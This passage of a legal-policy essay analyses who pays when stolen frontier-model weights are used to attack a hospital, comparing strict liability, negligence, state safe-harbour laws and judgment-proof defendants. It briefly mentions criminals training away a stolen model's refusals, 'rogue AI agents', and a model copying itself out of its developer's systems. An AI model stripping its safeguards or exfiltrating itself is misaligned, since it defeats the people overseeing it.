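The phrase "fail to secure them" leaves some doubt about whether a developer with excellent security would be liable. The proposal's comparison with nuclear plants, whose owners must pay regardless of fault, suggests that the developer would be. The hospital's patients would get nothing under this proposal, because an attack on one hospital would fall far below any threshold based on Covid-19.

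The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures separate from its product-liability bill, has a lower threshold. It requires at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill adds up deaths caused by a single developer's models over twelve months, so a series of attacks with copies of the stolen model might qualify. If the hospital was important enough to the state's public health, the families could rely on the infrastructure provision instead.

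The bill is less clear on whether it covers theft. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, but does not list storage. However, it makes developers strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", with no exception for theft or deliberate misuse. The families would rely on that wording. The developer would answer that it only sets the liability for developing, training and releasing a model, and that a theft is none of these.

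If the criminals trained away the model's refusals, the bill would still cover the developer, because it applies to the maker of any base model from which an altered model derives. But it excludes companies whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause, so the dispute about the criminals' intervening acts could return. Oddly, a developer that publishes its weights is liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years, while neither limit expressly applies to a developer whose weights were stolen. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier development with storing explosives, which makes the omission of storage from the bill's list even stranger.

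Rhode Island's bills would not help the families. Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the first in 2025. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, Gu described it as narrowly about accidents, when a system "does something harmful that the user never intended". The bill also gave developers a defence if the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). Carson and three colleagues tried again with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It would make developers liable however careful they had been, but not if the user intended the conduct, or if the user or someone who modified the model was at fault. Both exceptions would apply here, because the criminals who attacked the hospital intended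 the harm and whoever removed the model's refusals was also at fault.

Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, opposed even this narrow bill, arguing that a developer could be liable for what strangers did with a model it had published and that this would discourage open release. On March 26, a committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50.

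*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a RAND study published the day before, gives some idea of how policy specialists see such measures. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar questioned 24 American experts in AI technology and policy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate options over several rounds and can revise their views. Over three rounds, the experts considered how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were.

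The experts rated most categories as uncertain on both counts and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. Neither group includes strict liability or any other rule about damages, so the headline results neither endorse nor reject it. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, which makes state bills more important. But the panel had only 24 people, and they answered more than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The study was about preventing catastrophes, while liability is also meant to compensate victims.

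### The case for making developers pay regardless of fault

Strict liability would simplify lawsuits because the two sides would not need experts to argue about RAND's security levels, other developers' secret practices, or whether a second approver would have read the request. The Future of Life Institute argues that it is unfair to make victims prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence. In a theft case, this argument is persuasive for evidence about the developer's security, but not for evidence about what the criminals did with their copy.

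The other main argument for strict liability concerns thefts that no reasonable precaution would prevent. In the earlier example based on Ramakrishnan's figures, a developer with the comprehensive safety regime still left $200 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a developer that has taken enough care can ignore this remaining harm, and the victims bear it. Strict liability makes the developer count it as a cost of the model, which gives the developer a reason to consider whether the model is worth training and whether to keep old copies, as well as how well to guard them.

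Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to a shop for the scenery. The extra distance endangers pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the choice careless. If drivers were strictly liable, this one would have to weigh the scenery against the risk to other people.

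He argues that developers would not get the same indulgence, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but not a decision to release a dangerous system whose behaviour nobody can control. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that a model's harmful behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. As his drug and cricket cases suggested, a jury can find that a company was careless to undertake an activity at all.

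This answer is less convincing for storage. To win in negligence, the families would have to show that the developer should never have trained the model, or should have deleted it, and many judges would hesitate to put that question to a jury. Under strict liability, the developer decides whether to train and keep the model, since it knows far more than a court about the model's value and its own security, and it pays damages if the stolen model causes harm. That incentive works properly only if the developer could afford the damages.

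Negligence claims have the advantage of exposing bad conduct, because to prove carelessness, claimants have to find out what managers knew and which warnings they ignored. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from such disclosures can deter a company more than the money it pays. If the families could win without describing the developer's security, the public might never learn how the weights got out. But claimants would still have some reason to investigate, because evidence of recklessness can bring punitive damages.

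### Whether the public would lose anything

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although much of the benefit goes to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would make the model refuse many requests from honest students. He gives vaccines as a real example of a valuable product whose makers probably left the market or produced too little because they could be sued.

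By contrast, a commentary published by LawAI, a research institute, argues that if frontier AI creates more value than harm, companies should be able to build it at a profit even after paying for the harm. This is true only if they can collect enough of the value. Weil proposes that governments subsidise useful AI separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy would not change a developer's incentive to refuse a particular risky request. A subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to run.

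Most of this has much less force against liability for theft. A developer can guard its weights better without refusing any student's question or giving its customers worse service. The public gains nothing from storage that lets one employee take a copy. Strict liability for theft would therefore push developers mainly towards better security and fewer copies of the weights.

But nobody can sell access to a secret model without storing it, so a charge on storage is partly a charge on the model. Suppose an old model earns its developer $5 million a year and is worth $30 million a year to outside researchers, who pay nothing for it. After every reasonable precaution, the expected harm from a theft is $20 million a year. Keeping the model would benefit society by $15 million a year overall, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would delete the model because it would lose $15 million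 a year by keeping it. These figures are invented, but the problem is real for models that scientists study or that outside experts test for dangers. A developer liable for any theft from a tester may refuse to give testers a copy.

The developer could also reduce its liability by making the model less capable of hacking, which would affect customers who use that ability for defence. Ramakrishnan's objection applies here too, but less strongly, because the developer can also lower its expected payments by improving security. After releasing a model, it often has to choose between usefulness and risk.

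A legislature would also have to decide which stored models the rule should cover. Ramakrishnan points out that no clear boundary separates a model that can attack infrastructure on its own from one that is merely good at finding flaws in code. Thresholds based on the harm done, like those of Gopal and colleagues, avoid having to classify abilities in advance. But the result for victims is rather arbitrary, since the families of 99 people killed with a stolen model could have no strict-liability claim, while the families of 100 would have one.

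Strict liability is thus easier to justify for stolen weights than for released ones, at least for a small number of very dangerous models that few people outside the company need to hold. But if the rule covered only theft, a developer worried about paying for a theft could escape it by publishing the weights, which would make them available to any criminal.

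## Tying liability to a security standard

Conditional liability makes a developer's exposure to damages depend on whether it met a security standard that a legislature named in advance. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer learns whether its security was good enough only after a theft, when a jury decides. If meeting the standard gives the developer a defence or immunity, lawyers call the rule a safe harbour. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity in return for audits and disclosure as a carrot, and ordinary tort liability as a stick.

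### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose a law required developers to have two people approve any copying of frontier weights and to pass a yearly outside audit. The law could attach consequences to that standard in four ways.

| Design | If the developer met the standard | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity for compliance | The families recover nothing | Ordinary negligence |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The families must prove that the standard was not enough | Ordinary negligence |
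| Presumption of negligence, or strict liability, for non-compliance | Ordinary negligence | The developer must prove that it was careful, or pays regardless |
| Cap on damages for compliance | The families must prove negligence and recover only up to the cap | Ordinary negligence, with no cap |

Full immunity can defeat even a strong claim. The developer could have the two-person rule and still lose the weights because a colleague approved the bribed employee's request without reading it. If a cheap limit on outgoing data would have stopped the copying, a jury could find the developer careless for not having one. With immunity, the judge would dismiss the case because the standard did not include such a limit.

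A presumption of care may change very little, though it sounds like a milder version of this, because the families already have to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption matters only if the law requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if jurors told to presume reasonable care don't consider the evidence further.

The third design would help the families most in the hospital case as it happened, because nobody had to approve the employee's copy. The developer would have to prove that it was careful despite this, which would be difficult, and under strict liability proof of care would not be a defense. But the law should require some link between the missed requirement and the theft. A developer that filed its audit report a week late shouldn't have to pay for a theft that the report could not have prevented.

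A cap leaves the families with a claim but reduces what they can recover. If their losses came to $60 million and the cap was $20 million, they would recover a third. The cap also weakens the developer's reason to do more than the standard requires. Without it, the developer could justify spending up to $600,000 to remove a 1% chance of paying $60 million. With it, the developer could justify only $200,000.

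The four designs change only what a claimant must prove about the developer's conduct and how much the developer pays, so none of them would help the families prove that the criminals used the stolen model.

### Safe harbours for personal data

American states have tried this approach for data breaches since 2018, when Ohio passed the first such law. It grew out of a 2012 breach at Nationwide that exposed millions of records and led to five years of investigations. Curtiss (2026) recounts in *Carrot Beats Stick* that nobody in the settlement talks could say what reasonable security was. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, asked a group of private-sector experts which practices companies should follow and how to get companies to adopt them. The group thought scaring businesses had not worked and proposed giving them an economic reason to improve their security.

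Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company has a complete defence to a tort claim over a data breach if it can show that:

- it had a written security programme and complied with it;
- the programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- the programme's scale suited the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of better tools.

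The defence does not cover breach of contract or violations of other statutes. The company also has to prove that it qualifies. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* says this may be hard because many of the frameworks are general and tend to lack formal certification.

A developer could not use Ohio's law after a theft of weights, because the law defines a data breach as the loss of information about individuals that creates a risk of identity theft or fraud. The hospital has a better chance of using a law like this against patients who sue over copied records. Oklahoma wrote its 2023 law for hospitals and extended the protection to other businesses in January 2026.

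Later states changed Ohio's bargain considerably, as Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) describes.

| State and year | What the law protects against | Notable condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Tort claims over a data breach | The company must comply with its own programme |
| Utah, 2021 | Also claims over a poor response or a failure to notify | No defence if the company knew of the threat and did not act in time |
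| Connecticut, 2021 | Punitive damages only | No protection for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Iowa, 2023 | Tort claims over a data breach | Security spending must at least equal the probable loss |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Class actions only | No programme needed, but no protection for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | Punitive damages only | Only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

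Small differences in wording could decide a case about a bribed insider. Ohio requires a company to comply with its own programme, so a claimant could argue that the company failed to comply when an employee broke the rules by copying files for a bribe. Utah requires only reasonable compliance, so the company would probably keep its defence despite one disloyal employee. But Utah's exception for known threats would help the families if managers did nothing after a warning that one person could copy the weights.

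Iowa's condition resembles the Hand formula, but it compares a company's whole security budget with its expected loss instead of weighing each further precaution. In the earlier example based on Ramakrishnan's figures, the developer faced $4 billion of expected harm before it took any precautions. If Iowa's test used that figure, the developer would have to spend $4 billion, although the best available regime cost $200 million. If the test used the expected harm remaining after precautions, the best regime would just pass, because it cost $200 million and left $200 million of expected harm. Under either reading, money wasted on useless equipment would count toward meeting the test.

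There is little evidence on whether any of these laws has improved security. Ohio's legislative staff predicted fewer lawsuits and quicker dismissals, but neither would show that fewer thefts occurred. Data breaches nationally rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel, but most states had no safe harbour in those years, and nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without the laws. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024.

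According to IAPP's *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, whether Ohio businesses take up the defence probably depends on whether they find it worth its cost. A small shop might not, but a frontier developer very likely would, since a security programme costs little compared with the damages the developer could owe after a disaster. Because developers can be expected to aim for the standard, its level matters more for AI.

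### Federal protection for anti-terrorism technology

Congress went further after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Companies worried that a single missed bomb could bankrupt the maker of a bomb detector. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) review an anti-terrorism product or service and give its seller one of two levels of liability protection.

Under the Act's lower level, designation, DHS sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and the seller owes victims of a terrorist attack no more than that amount. Victims must sue in federal court and cannot get punitive damages. The higher level, certification, adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence, which would normally end the claim. A victim can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in giving information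 to DHS.

In return, a government agency examines the technology before anything goes wrong. For certification, the seller must show that the product works as intended, conforms to its specifications and is safe to use. Ohio has no comparable check, so an opposing lawyer may be the first to examine a company's programme. But a SAFETY Act designation typically lasts five to eight years, which is far too long for protections around a frontier model.

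The Act's protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an act of terrorism took place, and no secretary appears to have done so. The Act came closest to being tested after the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM Resorts owned the hotel from which the gunman fired, and its security contractor for the festival held a certification. In 2018 MGM sued more than a thousand victims, asking federal courts to declare that the Act protected it. The company and its insurers later agreed to a settlement of about $800 million, so no court ruled on the question.

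A product that guards the weights might be an anti-terrorism technology, though a frontier model itself is not. DHS certified products from the cybersecurity company FireEye in 2015. Under DHS's rules, victims can sue only the seller over the failure of an approved product, so a developer that bought one could also be protected. The hospital attack might count as terrorism, because the Act's definition covers methods intended to cause mass injury or loss and does not require a political motive. The developer would still face the families' claim, because it concerns the developer's own approval procedure rather than a failed product.

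### SB 1047 and private certification

California came close to making weight security a legal duty in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, developers would have had to take reasonable measures against unauthorised access and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as state-backed hackers. The bill would also have required them to follow a written safety protocol, hire outside auditors from 2026, and report a theft of weights within 72 hours. SB 1047 dealt with theft more directly than the other AI proposals discussed here.

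The bill did not create a safe harbour. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols, but none of these factors would have been conclusive. Victims could not have sued under the bill, although they could have cited a violation in a negligence claim.

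Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no equivalent of SB 1047's requirement that security be reasonable.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes immunity for developers that meet a standard. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose one of these bodies, pass its audit every year, and receive immunity from tort claims over "misuse by others". The immunity would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that stopped complying. Ball also suggests milder versions.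 The immunity could end, or become a presumption of reasonable care, for incidents above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. Alternatively, the presumption could replace immunity for all incidents.

It is unclear whether this covers a theft. A criminal who runs a stolen model is certainly someone else misusing it, but Ball elsewhere describes the protection as being for misuse by customers or users, and a thief is not a customer. The families could also use one of his comparisons against the developer. He argues that nobody should be able to sue a power company because a customer misused electricity, though the company can be liable if it neglects its lines and they start a fire. A developer that leaves weights where one employee can copy them is much more like the power company that neglects its lines.

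Ball's main reason for immunity is also weaker when applied to theft. He fears that judges and juries without expertise will write the rules for AI, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. That worry is reasonable for rulings on which abilities a model may have, but a ruling that two people should approve any copying of the weights would hardly delay anyone.

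California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put a similar plan into law. The Attorney General would have licensed private certifiers for three years at a time, and certified developers would have had a legal defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Certifiers would have had to explain how they would deal with several dangers, including cybersecurity threats and the "exfiltration" of models. Because "exfiltration" can mean either that a model copies itself out of its developer's systems or that a thief copies it, the bill covered theft only in general terms, if at all. It did not pass in 2025.

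The federal RISE Act has a narrower purpose. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 to protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work for clients. To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its design instructions, and keep both up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill does not address weight security, and it would not affect the families, because criminals attacking a hospital are not professionals serving a client. The bill does not appear to have advanced beyond committee.

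### Illinois and immunity for the largest disasters

The most generous AI safe harbour in any recent bill is in Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not if it was merely careless.

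Critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The hospital attack would probably fall below the threshold. Curtiss cites a University of Minnesota study in which deaths among admitted patients rose by 35–41% during ransomware attacks, so a hospital that would normally have lost ten patients in that time might lose about four more. Their families could still sue for ordinary negligence, but if criminals used the same stolen model to make a biological weapon that killed 100 people, those victims' families could not do so unless the developer had been reckless.

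Illinois does the reverse of what Ball suggests, which is to reduce protection for the largest losses. One argument for the Illinois version is that a disaster on that scale could destroy a company. But it removes the threat of damages where the developer's precautions matter most.

The bill does not specify whether it covers stolen models. Its definition of critical harm applies to damage that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, regardless of who was running it, so a developer would have a good argument that stolen models are covered. The protocol must summarise how the developer secures unreleased weights from transfer "by internal or external parties", almost the same wording as in SB 53. This requirement sets no minimum level of security, and the developer can redact details.

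The conditions are also poorly suited to theft because they depend on the model's release. A developer must have followed its protocol before release and published its transparency report at the time of release. If the stolen model was never released, there is no such report, and victims could argue that the immunity never took effect. For a released model, the wording seems to let the developer neglect its protocol after release, which would leave victims protected only by the exception for recklessness.

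A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The EU code would impose a substantive security requirement because it requires protection against insiders. The testing agreement is about evaluating models and does not have to cover how the developer stores the models.

The bill has stalled, and was last sent back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, on July 6. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audit duty begins in January 2028, and victims cannot sue under the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.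 An auditor's report could still be useful evidence in a negligence case, especially if it included a warning to the developer about access to the weights.

### Proposals in Washington

Recent proposals in Congress have moved away from immunity. Around the start of October 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. Using a stolen model to attack a hospital is misuse in the ordinary sense of the word, but concern about rogue agents does not by itself make a developer liable for storing the weights poorly. A statute would need to specify what the developer had to do wrong, especially if it imposed criminal liability,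 because a company should be able to tell in advance what conduct is criminal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November by the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines federal legislation. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. A regulator would enforce these rules, and none of them would by itself give victims a claim or developers a defence. Their usefulness in a theft case would depend on whether the assessments and tests covered how developers store weights.

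Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, does address theft. It proposes that frontier developers protect their whole development environment against outside and inside threats and regularly test their defences. Developers would also describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. If Congress made these measures mandatory, the families could cite a violation much as they would cite a violation of state law, unless Congress also blocked their claim.

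A bill's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could be unreceptive, since President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Who writes the standard and who checks it

The level of the standard matters more than the form of legal protection. If a legislature chose RAND's security level SL2, a developer could earn immunity without being able to stop a bribed employee. If it chose SL5, which RAND judged out of reach in 2024, developers would have no reason to pursue immunity they could not earn. A sensible law would require stronger security for more dangerous models, so someone would have to test the models as well as the developers' security.

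Ball would leave most of this to private bodies that compete for developers' business. Developers may then choose the most lenient. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse made a related complaint in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected*, arguing that Ohio's safe harbour would encourage a race to the bottom. Ball answers that the government could take away a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer certified by that body would then lose its immunity. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency.

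That answer has two weaknesses in the case of theft. Officials may hesitate to strip protection from companies that did nothing wrong, and Ball calls the power a blunt instrument. Reputation also works only when people can see failures, and a theft of weights can go unnoticed, so a lenient certifier could look as good as a strict one for years. Anthropic's plan addresses the problem more directly. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that a system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers. Evaluators could not have financial ties to the developers they evaluate. This reduces the competition that Ball values, but a security auditor's independence is probably worth more than a lower fee.

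Standards also go out of date. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt after a framework changes, and Connecticut gives them six months. An open-weight model matched the hacking ability of a leading closed model in about five months. Under a grace period like Ohio's, a developer could keep its immunity for a year by following rules written for much weaker models. Ball's yearly audits have the same weakness unless a large jump in a model's abilities triggers a new audit.

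One solution is to require a process instead of a fixed list of measures. Ray (2022), in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*, argues that Ohio's law already does this in effect, because the frameworks it adopts have companies assess their own risks and respond to them. A process requirement goes out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular kind of encryption, but it is easier to satisfy with paperwork. A court may also have to decide whether the company's assessment was reasonable, which would reopen much of the dispute that the safe harbour was supposed to prevent. For frontier weights, combining a short list of fixed requirements, such as two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, with a duty to assess other risks would probably work better than either approach alone.

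A safe harbour can also remove a developer's incentive to keep few records. If the developer has to prove that it met a standard, as under Ohio's law, missing records hurt its case. It would then have a reason to keep the logs that investigators need after a theft.

### When a protected developer loses its weights anyway

A developer that complies with the standard can still have its model weights stolen, particularly by a foreign intelligence service. Ordinary negligence law would often excuse that developer anyway, so immunity would often make no difference to people harmed with the stolen weights. But it would prevent them from arguing, for example, that the developer should have deleted an old model or postponed training until its security improved. A standard for security measures and approvals does not address whether the developer should have had the model at all. Legislators could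 fix part of this problem by limiting how many copies a protected developer keeps and for how long.

Immunity also leaves the loss with the victims. Ball criticises lawsuits as an expensive way to compensate people because only about half of the money paid goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays injured people from a fund, which his safe harbour lacks, so the hospital's patients could claim only against the criminals, whom the police never found.

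The law should also specify when the developer must have met the standard. In the hospital case, months passed between the theft and the attack. If certification at the time of the injury were enough, a developer could lose its weights through poor security, then improve it and be certified before the attack harmed anyone. The date of the theft is the better test, because that is when the security failed. Protection should also depend on what the developer does after the theft. A developer that discovers a theft and hides it to protect its share price deprives hospitals of a warning, and there is little reason to let it keep its immunity for having met the standard earlier.

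A state can give only limited protection from liability. Ohio's defence applies to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts. If Illinois had passed SB 3444 and a stolen model had caused 100 deaths in Florida, a Florida court applying Florida law would not normally have to honour the Illinois immunity. This is one reason Ball would prefer a federal law. A federal safe harbour would apply in every state, so a mistake in setting the standard would affect victims nationwide.

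## When the loss is larger than anyone can pay

All the rules discussed so far assume that a developer held liable can pay the damages. The developer could easily pay for the attack on one hospital, where the families' losses might come to tens of millions of dollars. But someone with the same weights could try to release a disease or shut down a power grid, and the damage might exceed everything the developer owns. Most of the victims' losses would then go unpaid, and the threat of damages would give the developer less reason to be careful.

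### Why a company ignores harm beyond its assets

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay a damages award in full. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

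In his model, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company whose assets, y, are smaller than L will instead minimise x + p(x)y if it is strictly liable and indifferent to risk. It takes too little care because each precaution reduces its own expected losses by less than it reduces society's.

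A company that takes enough care is not liable under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Shavell found that a strictly liable company's care rises gradually with its assets. Under negligence, a company's care jumps to the full required level once its assets reach a certain point, which is lower than the harm it could do.

Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue for negligence. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but earns a higher profit. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer way, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer way might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and even a slightly better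 chance of avoiding bankruptcy is worth a lot. The same reasoning applies to a choice between two ways of storing a model. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good precautions offer some protection from bankruptcy, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

### A developer with $5 billion to lose

The three safety regimes used earlier to test reasonable care can also test this argument. The catastrophe would cost $200 billion, but Ramakrishnan's developer has only $5 billion. Under the basic regime, the risk of catastrophe is 1%, so the developer expects to pay $50 million in damages on top of $10 million for precautions. The table gives its total expected cost under each rule, in millions of dollars.

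| Regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime | Negligence, if courts require only the advanced regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. It makes the same choice under negligence if courts require the comprehensive regime, which is the right level of care under the Hand formula. The developer would rather spend $60 million and risk bankruptcy than spend $200 million to comply. If courts require only the advanced regime, it complies, because that costs only $50 million. A court that requires too little care can therefore get more care from a poor developer than a court that requires the right amount.

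Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, depending on how closely courts tie reasonable care to reductions in risk. His figures support this for the advanced regime, which the developer would choose over the basic one if it had a better than 60% chance of satisfying a jury. But no jury decision could make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for a company with so little to lose.

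A richer developer would adopt the comprehensive regime if it had more than about $30 billion at stake under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. Between those two figures, negligence is the better rule because only it would lead the developer to adopt the regime. Above $37.5 billion, either rule would.

Economists disagree about how general this advantage is. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if precautions cost money, as most security does, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, because a company near bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that victims could otherwise have collected. The effect is tiny in this example, where subtracting the cost of precautions from the $5 billion lowers each strict-liability total by at most $250,000.

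The calculation also assumes that victims can always trace the harm to the developer. If attribution is so difficult that they can do this after only one theft in five, the developer's expected damages fall by four-fifths, and the two thresholds rise to $150 billion and $187.5 billion. Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion would then face the same expected cost, $20 million, with the basic regime as with no precautions. Under negligence, it would no longer pay $50 million for the advanced regime.

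Courts could in theory correct for untraced thefts by multiplying damages by five whenever a victim traces one. This could work for a loss as small as the hospital's, but not for a loss that already takes everything the developer has. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan study both defendants who escape lawsuits and those who cannot pay. They challenge the common view that negligence works better for both problems, and find that it can leave society better off, worse off or no different.

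### What today's developers have at stake

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. These valuations can change quickly, but even a tenth of either would exceed the $37.5 billion threshold. If victims could trace only one theft in five, the thresholds would be higher, and a two-thirds fall in valuation would put Anthropic below both and OpenAI below the one for strict liability.

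These figures are more reassuring about deterrence than about compensation. A company's owners can lose its whole value, so they have reason to protect it. But much of that value is expected future profit, which would shrink after a disaster. In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data centres, also generally collect from those assets before injured people do. Ramakrishnan cites a forecast that big American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. That shows how much they can raise, but victims could not collect money already spent.

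Small developers could pay much less, and some of them may soon train models as dangerous as today's best. A large company can also put a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts normally hold only the subsidiary responsible for its debts, and only occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" to make the parent pay. Shavell suggests doing this more widely where the parent can control the risk. In the hospital case, piercing the veil would matter only if the company holding the weights had almost no assets. Even OpenAI, at its 2025 valuation, could not pay for a $1 trillion loss in full.

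### Thieves who cannot pay, or do not have to

Victims could also sue the people who committed the crimes. The bribed employee might have only a house and some savings, and the police never found the criminal group. If a foreign state stole and used the weights, it could afford the damages, but an American court might have no power to order it to pay.

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 bars most lawsuits against foreign states in American courts. It makes an exception for injuries and property damage in the United States, but courts have generally required the whole wrong to take place there. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by an American who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. A state that attacked a hospital from its own territory would make the same argument.

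Congress has made further exceptions for terrorism. Some victims can sue a country that the American government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. The list includes Iran and North Korea but not China or Russia. A 2016 law also allows some suits against other countries over international terrorism that injures people in the United States. The families would have to show that the attack falls under one of these exceptions, prove who ordered it, and find assets to seize. In 2018 a judge ordered North Korea to pay about $500 million over the death of the American student Otto Warmbier, but it keeps few assets that American courts can reach.

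### Who pays the thief's share

If a jury finds both the developer and the criminals responsible, the law determines how much the families can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the families can collect all their damages from any one wrongdoer, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share, so the families cannot collect the shares of those who have disappeared.

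In 2000, the American Law Institute recommended a rule for cases like this in section 14 of its Restatement on apportionment. A defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Without this rule, a defendant could reduce what it owes by pointing to the crime it should have prevented. To use this rule, the families would have to show that the developer had a duty to guard against the risk of the attack, not only the theft.

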